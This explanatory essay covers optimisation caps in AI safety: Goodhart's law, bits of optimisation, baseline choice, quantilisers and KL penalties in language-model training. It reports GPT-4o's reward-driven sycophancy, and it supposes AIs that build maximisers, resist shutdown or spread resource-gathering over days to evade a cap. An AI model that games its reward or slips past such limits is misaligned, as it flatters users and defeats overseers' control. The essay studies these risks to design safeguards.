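# Extreme optimisation and its dependence on a baseline distribution

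## What a limit on optimisation is meant to do

In AI safety research, an optimisation cap is a rule that limits how strongly an AI system may select for a high score on the goal its designers gave it. Designers can seldom write down everything they want, so they give the system a measurable proxy. Pursuing the proxy moderately well will usually do some good, but pursuing it too strongly may ruin whatever the proxy leaves out. A cap is meant to prevent that damage while keeping the benefits of moderate optimisation.

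A cap on optimisation is usually defined relative to a baseline distribution, which is a probability distribution over what might otherwise have happened. A system optimises hard if it brings about something very unlikely under that baseline. Somebody has to choose the baseline, and the choice can change how strongly the same system counts as optimising.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

People often use proxies for what they care about. Schools care about education and look at test scores, and people who care about their health count their steps. This often does little harm, and the real aim may be too hard to measure in any other way. The problem that sometimes follows is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, gives the example of a university department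 that sets out to maximise its publication count. At first the research improves too, but time is short and the count doesn't measure originality, so the department soon sends journals many variations on one paper.

OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025 with GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. An update that month added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings were a sensible proxy, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release.

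OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), openly acknowledges the missed warnings. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users looked good, and OpenAI relied on the trial. Such trials draw partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this one partly repeated the measure that had gone wrong. However, OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and the account does not specify how much the ratings contributed.

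Neth examines a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed in 2020 to explain why a helpful proxy can become harmful when a system optimises it harder. In the model, the world has several features that compete for limited resources, and the proxy covers only some of them. Under these assumptions, maximising the proxy completely drives every feature it omits to the lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy does count, and score higher, so it would not yet have reached the maximum.

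A toy example of Neth's puts numbers on this. Happiness *x* and beauty *y* both matter, and the true value of the world is their sum. Resources restrict the world to states where 2^*x* + 2^*y* is no more than 20. The proxy counts happiness alone. Here is one route a system might take as it pushes the proxy up from a start of three units of each:

| | Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
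| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources run out | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Beauty begins to pay for happiness | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The world gets better before it gets worse, and most of the damage comes at the very end, when gaining the last quarter-unit of happiness means losing two units of beauty. A system that stopped a little short of the maximum would have avoided nearly all of it. But if the world starts with two units of each, for a total of 4, even fully maximising the proxy leaves it slightly better off. Neth's condition for real harm therefore refers to the status quo. Maximising the proxy ends up worse than doing nothing if some neglected feature is now above its minimum and no feasible gain elsewhere could make up for losing it entirely. That seems plausible for many things people care about, but the result concerns the long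 run and doesn't establish how soon the decline will begin.

One remedy is to watch the results and stop when they get worse. Neth discusses this as "chill optimization" and finds it plausible for public policy. It is less plausible for AI, because people have to be able to tell that true value is falling, the effects have to show up promptly, and the system must not resist being switched off. Monitoring more or less worked with GPT-4o because the flattery was obvious within days. For slower or irreversible harms, a limit has to be in place beforehand. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue for such a limit in *Take Goodhart Seriously* on the ground that nobody can locate in advance the point at which a proxy breaks down. If they are right, that point can't be used to decide where to set the limit.

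### One pink car

A limit on optimisation is meant to keep a very capable AI from pursuing its task too hard. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2016) imagines asking such an AI to paint a car pink. The AI paints the car and stops, rather than going on to fill the galaxies with pink cars, because it isn't optimising that hard. Yudkowsky calls this mild optimisation. It differs from telling the AI to keep its side effects small, which might also help, because an AI could pursue small side effects as relentlessly as pink cars, for instance by freezing everything within reach so that nothing changes.

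Capping the utility an AI can gain does not limit the effort it puts into gaining it. Suppose its utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is, gives 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds nothing, but GreaterWrong's *Mild optimization*, a reference entry on the idea, explains why the AI may still go to extreme lengths. It can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, since the paint might peel or the camera might be faulty, and it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car above one with a 0.999 chance. It therefore always has some reason to add another coat of paint, guard the garage or make a few thousand spare cars. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it even slightly more probable that at least one car is pink, then that is the best plan under the capped function.

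Another idea, called satisficing, is to let the AI accept any plan that is good enough, such as one with at least a 0.95 chance of a pink car. This is an improvement because the AI may paint one car and stop, but the rule doesn't require it to. A plan with a 0.99999999 chance is also acceptable, whatever it does to the galaxies. So is a plan in which the AI rewrites itself as a maximiser or builds one to do the job. As Yudkowsky puts it, "there's no upper limit on how hard a satisficer approves of optimizing". He therefore wants mildness to be reflectively stable, meaning that a mild AI would not approve of creating something that optimises harder than it does.

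The rule could have a ceiling as well as a floor. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops a design roughly like this, in which agents aim for an expected result inside a target range and use performance and safety criteria to choose among the ways of getting there. The design needs those criteria because a plan's expected score indicates very little about how extreme the plan is. If an AI only had to keep the chance of a pink car between 0.95 and 0.96, it could build its galactic paint works and then use a random number to decide whether to switch it on, with the odds set to put the chance in that range.

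### Putting a number on how hard a system optimises

Most proposals for a cap are therefore based on how unusual the system's behaviour is rather than on its score, and measuring that requires probabilities. A probability distribution gives each possibility a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. A policy is a rule that gives a probability distribution over actions for every situation. A language model is a policy in this sense. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines one as a map from each prompt to a distribution over complete responses. The baseline distribution, or baseline, is the distribution we compare the policy with. It might describe what people would do, or what an earlier version of the system would have done.

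The most common measure of the gap between the policy and the baseline is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for each action to the baseline's, with each action weighted by how often the policy chooses it.

Suppose a user shows an assistant a weak business plan, and the assistant can give a frank, noncommittal or flattering reply. The baseline probabilities of these replies are ½, ¼ and ¼, and training changes them to ¼, ¼ and ½. The ratios of new to old probability are ½, 1 and 2, so their base-2 logarithms are −1, 0 and +1. The average of these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities, is ¼ × (−1) + ¼ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ¼ bit. An assistant that always flattered would be 2 bits from the same baseline, because it would have quadrupled the probability of flattery.

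The divergence is zero when the policy and the baseline agree exactly, and infinite if the policy ever does something to which the baseline gives zero probability. It depends on the baseline as well as the policy. If the baseline assistant had already flattered half the time and given each of the other two replies a quarter of the time, the same trained assistant would have a divergence of zero.

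The thesis to examine has three parts. First, a cap on optimisation needs a scale, because an instruction to optimise less hard has no definite content unless systems can be ranked by how hard they optimise. Second, the scale needs a baseline. Third, the baseline needs a description of actions, which specifies what counts as one action and which differences between actions to record. Each part can be disputed. For example, a limit on effort or computing seems to use a scale without a baseline. But if the thesis holds, an engineer who sets a cap has also taken a position on what would otherwise have happened, and it is fair to ask whether that position is a value judgement.

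### Caps in language-model training

Developers of language models already use something close to such a cap. When they train on human feedback, they usually fit a reward model to people's judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model is an imperfect proxy, and the language model may learn to exploit its errors. For that reason, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the training typically includes a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the model moves away from a reference policy. The reference policy is the baseline here, and according to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), it is usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage of training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the penalty as a deduction for making responses more probable when the reference policy gave them a low probability.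 The penalty is not a strict cap, because a large enough reward can outweigh the deduction for a large departure.

Published accounts disagree about how common the penalty is in 2026. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, call it ubiquitous in reinforcement learning for language models, and Huang and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still describe it as widely used. But *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes leaving the penalty out as common practice, and reports that doing so led to neither over-optimisation nor unstable training. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that, among methods that train on verifiable rewards (where a program can check the answer), some omit the penalty to allow bigger changes, while other work finds that a carefully designed one helps. None of these works counts how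 many training runs use the penalty. Most likely, it remains standard where the proxy is a learned reward model and has become optional where a program checks the answers. That would make some sense, since a test suite for code, though still a proxy for good code, probably offers fewer errors to exploit than a model of what people like.

Even when training includes the penalty, it may not limit how far the model moves. Shah and colleagues show that if a simple estimate of the divergence is put directly into the training loss, it does not, on average, push the model towards the reference policy, so training should behave much as if the penalty were absent. Huang and colleagues study methods that periodically reset the reference policy to the latest version of the model. Each stretch of training stays close to its own starting point, but over many resets the model moves as far from the original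 as the reward takes it.

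## Counting bits of optimisation

The KL divergence compares everything a policy does with everything the baseline would have done. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a simpler measure, which depends only on how good the result was and how likely a result that good would otherwise have been. It is based on the idea that strong optimisers reliably get results that rarely happen by chance. *Optimization*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong that Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, similarly defines an optimisation process as one that searches for actions that move the world into "otherwise-improbable states". This definition needs a baseline to specify what would happen otherwise.

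### From a ranking to a number

Suppose a company's AI agent must choose one of eight flights to book. To measure how hard the agent optimises, we first rank the possible outcomes by the agent's own goal. Here the goal is to save money, so the cheapest flight ranks first and the most expensive last. We also need a measure over the outcomes, meaning how much of the space of possibilities each one takes up. When the number of outcomes is finite, Yudkowsky suggests counting them, so each flight takes up one eighth.

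Now suppose the agent books the second-cheapest flight. Two of the eight flights are at least as good, so their share of the space is ¼. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of this share gives a score of 2 bits. The cheapest flight would have scored 3 bits, because only one flight in eight is that good. In general, an outcome *x* scores −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as *x*), where P is the measure.

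The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, so 10 bits is about one in a thousand and 20 bits about one in a million. Some results are far rarer, such as Yudkowsky's example of a play as good as Shakespeare's, which would take far more than a trillion random reshufflings of the letters in a book to produce.

Bits also add up across independent tasks. An agent that lands in the best quarter of outcomes on one task and the best eighth on another has achieved a result with a 1/32 chance, or 2 + 3 = 5 bits. One commenter on the post found it odd that a machine that perfectly solves a puzzle with eight possible states scores 3 bits, then 6 in total if it solves the puzzle again, though it hasn't become any better at puzzles. Under a cap of 20 bits, the machine could solve six puzzles but not a seventh, unless the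 count restarted each time.

Counting outcomes still uses a baseline, one on which all outcomes are equally likely. This can give badly wrong scores. A commenter on MacDermott's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) imagines a list in which one outcome is that the laws of physics continue to hold, and every other outcome is a different way for them to break. If there are a million such ways, anything that prefers the laws to hold scores about 20 bits without doing anything.

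MacDermott therefore uses a default distribution even where counting is possible. This distribution can represent our beliefs about what will happen if we don't act, or if we take some default action. A score of 2 bits then means the default probability of doing this well was ¼. Yudkowsky's own explanation of the measure likewise refers to a prior that describes the "unoptimized probabilities".

### One booking, three baselines

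The table below scores the eight flights under three baselines. In the first, all flights are equally likely. The second describes thrifty travellers, half of whom take the cheapest flight. The third describes the company's old booking software, which favoured an expensive partner airline. Each cell gives the flight's baseline probability and then its score in bits.

| Flight booked | All equally likely | Thrifty travellers | Old software |
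|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 1/8: 3 | 1/2: 1 | 1/128: 7 |
| Second | 1/8: 2 | 1/4: 0.42 | 1/128: 6 |
| Third | 1/8: 1.42 | 1/8: 0.19 | 1/64: 5 |
| Fourth | 1/8: 1 | 1/16: 0.09 | 1/32: 4 |
| Fifth | 1/8: 0.68 | 1/32: 0.05 | 1/16: 3 |
| Sixth | 1/8: 0.42 | 1/64: 0.02 | 1/8: 2 |
| Seventh | 1/8: 0.19 | 1/128: 0.01 | 1/4: 1 |
| Dearest | 1/8: 0 | 1/128: 0 | 1/2: 0 |

Booking the second-cheapest flight scores 2 bits if all flights are equally likely, 0.42 bits compared with thrifty travellers, and 6 bits compared with the old software. If the company caps the agent at 1 bit, the agent can't book any of the three cheapest flights when all flights are equally likely. Compared with thrifty travellers, it can book any flight, and compared with the old software, it can book only the two most expensive.

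In every column, a cheaper flight scores at least as many bits as a more expensive one. The flights at least as good as the cheapest are also at least as good as the second-cheapest, so the first group's total probability can't be larger than the second's, and a smaller probability means more bits. As long as we compare single outcomes under one ranking, a better result never counts as weaker optimisation, whatever the baseline.

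Once the outcomes are ranked, the baseline determines how many bits each one scores. The second-cheapest flight scores 20 bits if the two cheapest flights have a combined probability of 2^−20, or about one in a million, and the other six share the rest. A suitable baseline can give any outcome except the worst any positive number of bits. The worst outcome always scores zero, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst. For any list of scores that starts at zero for the most expensive flight and never falls as the flights get cheaper, there is a baseline that produces it. The scores also determine the baseline. If the cheapest flight scores 7 bits, its probability is 1/128. If the second-cheapest scores 6, the two together have a probability of 1/64, and so on for the remaining flights.

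If a regulator limited the company's agent to 20 bits of optimisation without specifying a baseline, the rule would have no definite meaning. Depending on the baseline, it could permit every flight or forbid all but the most expensive.

When actions have uncertain results, changing the baseline can even change which of two agents counts as optimising harder. MacDermott scores an action by averaging the bits over its possible outcomes. Suppose one agent always books the second-cheapest flight, while another waits for a last-minute deal and has an even chance of getting the cheapest flight or the most expensive. If the baseline treats all flights as equally likely, the first agent scores 2 bits and the second 1.5. If the baseline is instead how thrifty travellers choose, the first scores 0.42 bits and the second 0.5.

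These differences can be large even between sensible baselines. The thrifty travellers and the old software are both reasonable descriptions of what would have happened without the agent. Yudkowsky's own examples also use very different baselines. *Optimization* (2008), a blog post from a month or so earlier with the same title as the reference entry, discusses a Toyota Corolla. A random arrangement of the car's 10^29 or so atoms would practically never be a car. A Corolla is much less remarkable among the running vehicles that could be built from those atoms, some of which would be faster or safer. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes how people judging a machine tend to take for granted whatever a person could work out without effort. Against that baseline, a program that does something very improbable by the standards of random noise may seem to have achieved nothing. Yudkowsky thought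 in 2008 that this was one reason why people kept saying AI had made no progress.

### Zeros, songs and coins

A commenter named Toby objected to the 2008 post that the number of bits has little to do with how hard a task is. Suppose two tasks each call for a string of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same, so only two strings qualify. In the second, the string must be an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Far more than two strings meet that requirement, so the first task takes more bits of optimisation (9,999,999). Yet a few lines of code can solve the first task, while the second seems to require intelligence.

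Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people immediately see the short program. Someone who could only try random strings and check whether each one passed would find a song much sooner. So Toby and Yudkowsky have different baselines in mind. Coin flips almost never produce ten million zeros, but short computer programs often do. The zeros would therefore score few bits against a baseline that favours simple strings, such as one that another commenter suggested.

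A comment on Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) makes a similar objection with a different pair of tasks. Subtraction is trivial, while finding values that make a complicated logical formula true can be extremely hard, and no known method always does it quickly. Yet a random guess can have the same chance of solving a given subtraction as of solving a given formula. A pocket calculator would then get the same score as a machine that could solve any such formula.

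These objections show that bits don't measure intelligence. This isn't a problem for a cap on optimisation, which is meant to limit what a system does to the world, however cleverly it does it. Another commenter pointed out that a fool who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account has more optimisation power than Einstein. The comparison is strange as a ranking of intelligence but sensible as a ranking of who could do more damage. Critics also complained that the measure ignores time and computing, so a brute-force search through every possibility gets the highest score. The reply in Armstrong's thread was that the score depends on what the system actually achieves, so a machine that is destroyed before it finishes searching scores nothing.

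A high score can be harmless, so a cap can forbid harmless outputs. If the baseline is coin flips, a cap of 20 bits would forbid a program from printing 22 identical binary digits in a row.

Armstrong also worried that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI might find a solution that takes ten thousand more bits than the human one but is only slightly better, and Armstrong thought such an AI was nothing to fear. That seems right if the ranking includes everything people care about, but if the AI ranks outcomes by a proxy, it could be dangerous. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, most of the damage came with the last small gain in the proxy. An AI that optimises very hard for a tiny improvement may be doing a lot of harm that the proxy leaves out, so it is useful that the bit count keeps rising even when the score barely changes.

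The most serious problem for a cap is the opposite one, that something extreme can score low. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't land heads on its next flip. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy, to power an endless investigation into whether the coin is really gone. This scores slightly less than one bit, because the coin had a roughly even chance of not landing heads anyway.

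Changing the baseline won't help here. Another AI could achieve the same goal by putting the coin in a drawer. The ranking treats the two results as equally good, so they get the same score on every baseline. The capped utility function for the pink car has the same problem, because a goal that is either met or not met doesn't measure how far the AI went.

Yudkowsky's post suggests a partial remedy, which is to score plans instead of final outcomes. We would rank plans by how well we expect them to turn out, then measure how rare it is for a plan to rank at least as high as the chosen one. Building the Dyson sphere makes success slightly more certain than using the drawer does, and presumably very few plans make it that certain, so the sphere would score many more bits. But this requires a baseline over all possible plans, which is much harder to write down than one over eight flights.

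### What would have happened otherwise

When people call a result one in a million, they seem to have a million random tries in mind. Armstrong asked what those tries would be. A commenter on MacDermott's post raised the same question with the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. Counting possible states of the world doesn't capture this difference, since the count is the same wherever you are.

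A baseline that depends on location can fix this. Suppose that someone who makes no special effort has a 1 in 4 chance of getting a taco at lunchtime in Berkeley and a 1 in 4,096 chance in the desert. Then the taco scores 2 bits in Berkeley and 12 in the desert, which seems about right. But as the commenter put it, "figuring out the 'default' distribution is the entire problem". To assign those two probabilities, we already had to know how hard it is to get a taco in each place, which is more or less what we wanted to measure.

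The probabilities also depend on when the baseline starts. If the person in the desert packed a taco in a cool box that morning, having a taco for lunch is almost certain by noon and scores almost nothing, though it may have been very unlikely as of the previous evening. An AI could exploit this by gathering resources one day and using them the next. If each day's baseline includes the resources the AI already has, no single day has to score very highly. Something similar happens in language-model training when developers keep resetting the reference policy to the latest version of the model.

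*Meaning & Agency* (Demski, 2023) argues that the default is artificial to construct. It uses an old example from Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction but can predict that they will get to the airport. One natural baseline is a driver who turns at random. If there are eight junctions with three options each, and only one route arrives in time, a random driver has a 1 in 6,561 chance of arriving in time, and the friend scores about 12.7 bits.

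Yudkowsky, however, believes that the friend is trying to reach the airport and knows the way, rather than turning at random. His actual probability that the friend arrives in time might be 95%, and on that baseline the friend scores less than a tenth of a bit. To get the larger number, we have to ignore that the friend is competent and has a destination, but keep everything else we know, such as the street layout and traffic speed.

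Demski accepts that it may be clear how to do this in many cases, but not in general. Any explicit procedure would probably need a way to detect agents in order to determine what to forget. If so, we can use the measure to check something we have already decided is an agent, but not to find agents. Demski's alternative starts from an observer's honest beliefs. Roughly, Alice regards Bob as optimising for a goal if, after learning what Bob had chosen, she would make the same choice in pursuit of that goal. This still uses Alice's beliefs as a baseline, but she no longer has to pretend that Bob isn't there.

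### Supposing there is no optimiser

Defenders of the measure can concede a lot of this, because they never thought of bits as a property of the system alone. Yudkowsky explains the number of bits as how surprised you would be by the result if you assumed there were no optimisers around. The measure is openly Bayesian, meaning it works with degrees of belief and how evidence should change them. A highly optimised result is then strong evidence that an optimiser produced it.

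One critic in MacDermott's thread thought that, under this measure, optimisation disappears as knowledge grows. If I know exactly how an AI works, nothing it does will surprise me, so it apparently doesn't count as optimising. The reply was that the measure applies Bayes directly, so it always needs a prior, and that the surprise is conditional. We ask how surprising the result would be if there were no optimiser, whether or not we believe there is one, and learning how the AI works doesn't change the answer.

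A second reply in the thread gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. Suppose I put the chance that the room would be tidy without the robot at 1 in 2,048. If the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits. The calculation doesn't use my knowledge of the robot. If I were even more confident that the room would have stayed untidy, the robot would score higher.

I find this a good answer to the critic.

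The reply leaves a gap in the claim about evidence, which a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* noticed. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though the chance of doing that well without one is only 1 in 1,024. To infer that an optimiser is present, we also need to know what an optimiser would probably have done. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, gives another awkward case. A bottle cap keeps in water that could otherwise end up anywhere, but few people would call the cap an optimiser.

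Engineers who want to limit an AI can mostly ignore this gap. They already know the AI is there and where it is, so they don't need Demski's detector. But they have to decide what the world would be like without it. If the owner would tidy the room half the time without the robot, the robot scores 1 bit instead of 11 for the same work. If the owner would buy a different robot, the score would be close to zero.

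A baseline that leaves out the AI altogether can also give absurd results. Suppose an AI ranks every world in which it is running above every world in which it isn't. Then no outcome in the baseline is as good, by the AI's ranking, as any outcome in which it is switched on. The AI therefore scores infinitely many bits and exceeds any cap before it has done anything.

The thread on MacDermott's post also suggests replacing the imagined world with a controlled experiment in which the experimenter records what happens to a messy room with the robot, then resets the room and records what happens without it. This works quite well for a room, although the experimenter still has to decide whether the owner should be at home. But high scores take many trials to measure. If the robot's true score is 11 bits, the room will be tidy without it only about once in 2,000 trials, and at 20 bits, about once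 in a million. Engineers could draw a million responses from an earlier version of a language model, but they can't rerun a city's economy a million times without its AI systems. For effects on that scale, they would have to rely on a model of what would have happened, and choose its assumptions.

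## Quantile limits and KL budgets

The number of bits measures how unusual a result was after it has happened. An optimisation cap has to work earlier, while the system is choosing what to do. A quantiliser does this by picking at random from the best few per cent of actions in the baseline, and a KL budget does it by limiting how far a policy's probabilities can move from the baseline's.

### Picking at random from the top

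Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers in a 2016 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. A quantiliser needs a baseline distribution over actions, a proxy and a fraction *q*. It chooses an action in three steps:

1. Rank all the actions by the proxy, best first.
2. Go down the list until the actions so far have a total baseline probability of *q*. If the last action would take the total above *q*, count only as much of its probability as fits.
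3. Pick one of these actions at random, in proportion to the probability counted for it.

Suppose the company's flight-booking agent is a quantiliser with *q* = ½. If the baseline gives all eight flights equal probability, the agent picks at random among the four cheapest. If the baseline describes thrifty travellers, who take the cheapest flight half the time, that flight makes up the whole top half and the agent always books it. If the baseline is the old booking software, the top half contains every flight except the most expensive, and the agent books the second most expensive half the time.

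With *q* = 1, a quantiliser copies the baseline. As *q* shrinks, it behaves increasingly like a maximiser, except that it never takes an action that has zero probability under the baseline. When there are too many actions to list, engineers can approximate a quantiliser by sampling. For *q* = 0.01, they could draw 10,000 actions from the baseline, keep the 100 with the best proxy scores and pick one of those. This takes a lot of computation when *q* is very small.

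MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, suggests a baseline that weights actions by how likely a person is to take them. An AI tasked with lowering cancer rates might consider killing people before they develop cancer. Hardly anyone would do this, so a quantiliser with a moderate *q* would seldom do it either, however well the plan scored. The same reasoning may help with the worry that a satisficer could build a maximiser to do its work. If people almost never build one, a quantiliser will rarely do so either.

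### The guarantee

Write *D*(*a*) for the baseline probability of an action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) for the probability that the quantiliser takes it. The actions that the quantiliser keeps have a total baseline probability of *q*, and it scales them up so that they add up to 1. This multiplies each probability by 1/*q*, or by less for an action that only partly fits. The quantiliser never takes the remaining actions. So for every action,

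*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning the harm it does that the proxy leaves out, and suppose this is never negative. The quantiliser's expected hidden cost is

Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*) *c*(*a*),

and the sum on the right is the baseline's expected hidden cost. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 therefore has at most 10 times the baseline's expected hidden cost, and one with *q* = 0.01 has at most 100 times. The proof works for any hidden cost that is never negative, so designers don't need to know what their proxy has left out.

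Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee gets a higher expected proxy score. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the result. If a rule makes one action 2,000 times as likely as it is under the baseline, and that action carries the entire hidden cost, the expected cost rises 2,000-fold. The designers don't know which actions carry the cost, so to limit the rise to at most 1,000-fold, they need a rule that never makes any action more than 1,000 times as likely. Within that limit, the rule with the best expected proxy score raises the probability of the highest-scoring action as far as allowed, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is exactly what a quantiliser with *q* = 0.001 does.

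The theorem does not specify the best *q*, which depends on the baseline's expected hidden cost. Suppose that under the baseline, proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the expected hidden cost is 0.05. Copying the baseline gives an expected true value of 5 − 0.05 = 4.95. With *q* = 0.1, the average proxy score is 9.5 and the expected hidden cost is at most 0.5, so the expected true value is at least 9. With *q* = 0.01, the average proxy score rises only to 9.95, but the expected hidden cost could be 5, so the guaranteed value falls back to 4.95. If the baseline's expected hidden cost were 5, copying it would give the best guarantee.

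### The baseline's risk, multiplied

Suppose an investment company uses a quantiliser with *q* = 0.001 to choose trading plans, with expected profit as the proxy. This proxy ignores the possibility that a plan will crash the whole market. The baseline could be plans by cautious pension-fund managers, one in a million of which would cause a crash, or plans by daring traders, one in a thousand of which would.

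With the cautious managers as the baseline, the quantiliser's chance of causing a crash is at most 1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in a thousand. With the daring traders, it is at most 1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1, so the guarantee rules out nothing. In the worst case, the traders' market-crashing plans are also the most profitable on paper, so they make up exactly the top thousandth and the quantiliser always picks one.

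Both cases use the same quantiliser and the same proxy. All of the safety comes from the baseline, and quantilising sacrifices some of it for a better proxy score. To guarantee a risk of one in a thousand with the daring traders as its baseline, the company would have to set *q* = 1, which means imitating them.

The worst case may not happen. If the dangerous plans look no more profitable than the others, the quantiliser is as risky as its baseline. But ignoring the risk of a crash probably makes a plan look more profitable, so the company shouldn't count on this.

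The company also has to know the baseline's risk, which is hard when the risk is small. If it examines 10,000 of the managers' plans and none would cause a crash, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. With *q* = 0.001, that limits the quantiliser's risk to 30%. It would take about three million harmless plans to show that the rate is below one in a million. What the limit means also depends on whether an action is a single trade or a whole year's plan, because a risk of one in a thousand per trade becomes much larger over many trades.

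The guarantee also requires that the proxy never leaves out anything good. If one baseline plan in a hundred does 100 units of hidden harm, another one in a hundred does 100 units of hidden good, and the rest do neither, the average hidden effect is zero. But if the harmful plans have the best proxy scores, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 picks only those and does 100 units of harm. Carey shows that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, copying the baseline is the only strategy with any guarantee. If only how good they can be is limited, the quantiliser keeps a weaker guarantee. If only how bad they can be is limited, the best guarantee comes from either copying the baseline or maximising the proxy.

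### Quantilisers in three simple games

In 2019, Carey tested quantilisers on three tasks, each with a proxy that an agent could exploit. In Mountain Car, the agent is meant to drive out of a valley to a finish line as fast as possible, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot is meant to travel forwards without falling over, but the proxy rewards leaning forwards. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, which an agent can increase by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true score subtracts a penalty for this trick.

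The baselines were recordings of people playing Mountain Car (901 recordings), Hopper (3,835) and pinball (380). To build each quantiliser, Carey trained a neural network to imitate the fraction *q* of recordings with the best proxy scores, with *q* ranging from 0.5 down to 0.01. Carey compared these networks with one that imitated all the recordings and with an agent that used reinforcement learning to maximise the proxy.

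In all three games, the maximising agent got a high proxy score and a low true score, and the quantilisers did better. In Hopper, the quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation, while those with larger *q* improved on it little. In Mountain Car and pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theorem applies only to pinball, because the feature missing from that game's proxy can only do harm.

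One likely reason is a shortage of data. The top 1% of recordings is about 38 games for Hopper, but only 9 for Mountain Car and 4 for pinball. The theorem also concerns an exact quantiliser, and Carey's networks only imitated one. The experiments therefore support using a quantiliser instead of a maximiser, but give only weak evidence that it improves on copying people.

### The KL penalty

Developers of language models more often use a KL penalty. They look for the policy π that maximises

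(expected reward under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the reference policy and β sets how much each unit of divergence costs. The optimal policy has a simple form. It gives each response *y* a probability of

π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *r*(*y*) is the reward and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Call the policy in this formula π\*. Substituting it into the definition of KL divergence shows that, for any policy π, the objective equals β × log *Z* − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if π is π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the best choice.

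For the assistant that reviews business plans, the baseline probabilities of a frank, noncommittal or flattering reply were ½, ¼ and ¼. Suppose the reward model gives these replies 0, 1 and 2 points, and β is set so that each point doubles a reply's weight. The weights become ½ × 1, ¼ × 2 and ¼ × 4. Dividing by their total of 2 gives ¼, ¼ and ½, the assistant's probabilities after training. If the baseline assistant had instead flattered half the time and given each of the other replies a quarter of the time, the same reward and β would have produced an assistant that flatters 8 times in 11.

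Any policy can fit within any KL budget or exceed it, depending on the baseline. A policy that maximises the proxy as hard as possible has zero divergence from a baseline that already behaves the same way, so the budget does not restrain it. A policy that always gives one particular response diverges by 10 bits from a baseline that gives that response one time in 1,024, and by 100 bits from a baseline that gives it one time in 2^100.

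Changing the baseline can also change which of two policies has the larger KL divergence from it. An assistant that is always frank has a divergence of 1 bit from the first baseline and 2 bits from the second, while one that always flatters has 2 bits from the first and 1 bit from the second. A budget of 1.5 bits therefore allows only the frank assistant under the first baseline and only the flatterer under the second. Changing the baseline can't reverse the order of two definite outcomes when they are measured in bits of optimisation, because that order always follows the proxy's ranking. KL divergence doesn't depend on the ranking, so it also counts changes that have nothing to do with the proxy, such as always answering in French.

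The KL penalty and the quantiliser can produce the same policy when the reward is pass or fail, as when a program checks answers to mathematics problems. Dymetman shows that as β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to its correct answers. Of all the policies that always pass, this one is closest to the reference policy in KL divergence. If the reference model gets a problem right one time in 1,024, the restricted policy is the same as a quantiliser with *q* = 1/1024.

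However, a model in training can rarely match that policy exactly. Dymetman argues that lowering β then tends to concentrate the model on a few correct answers, which can become far more than 1,024 times as likely as before.

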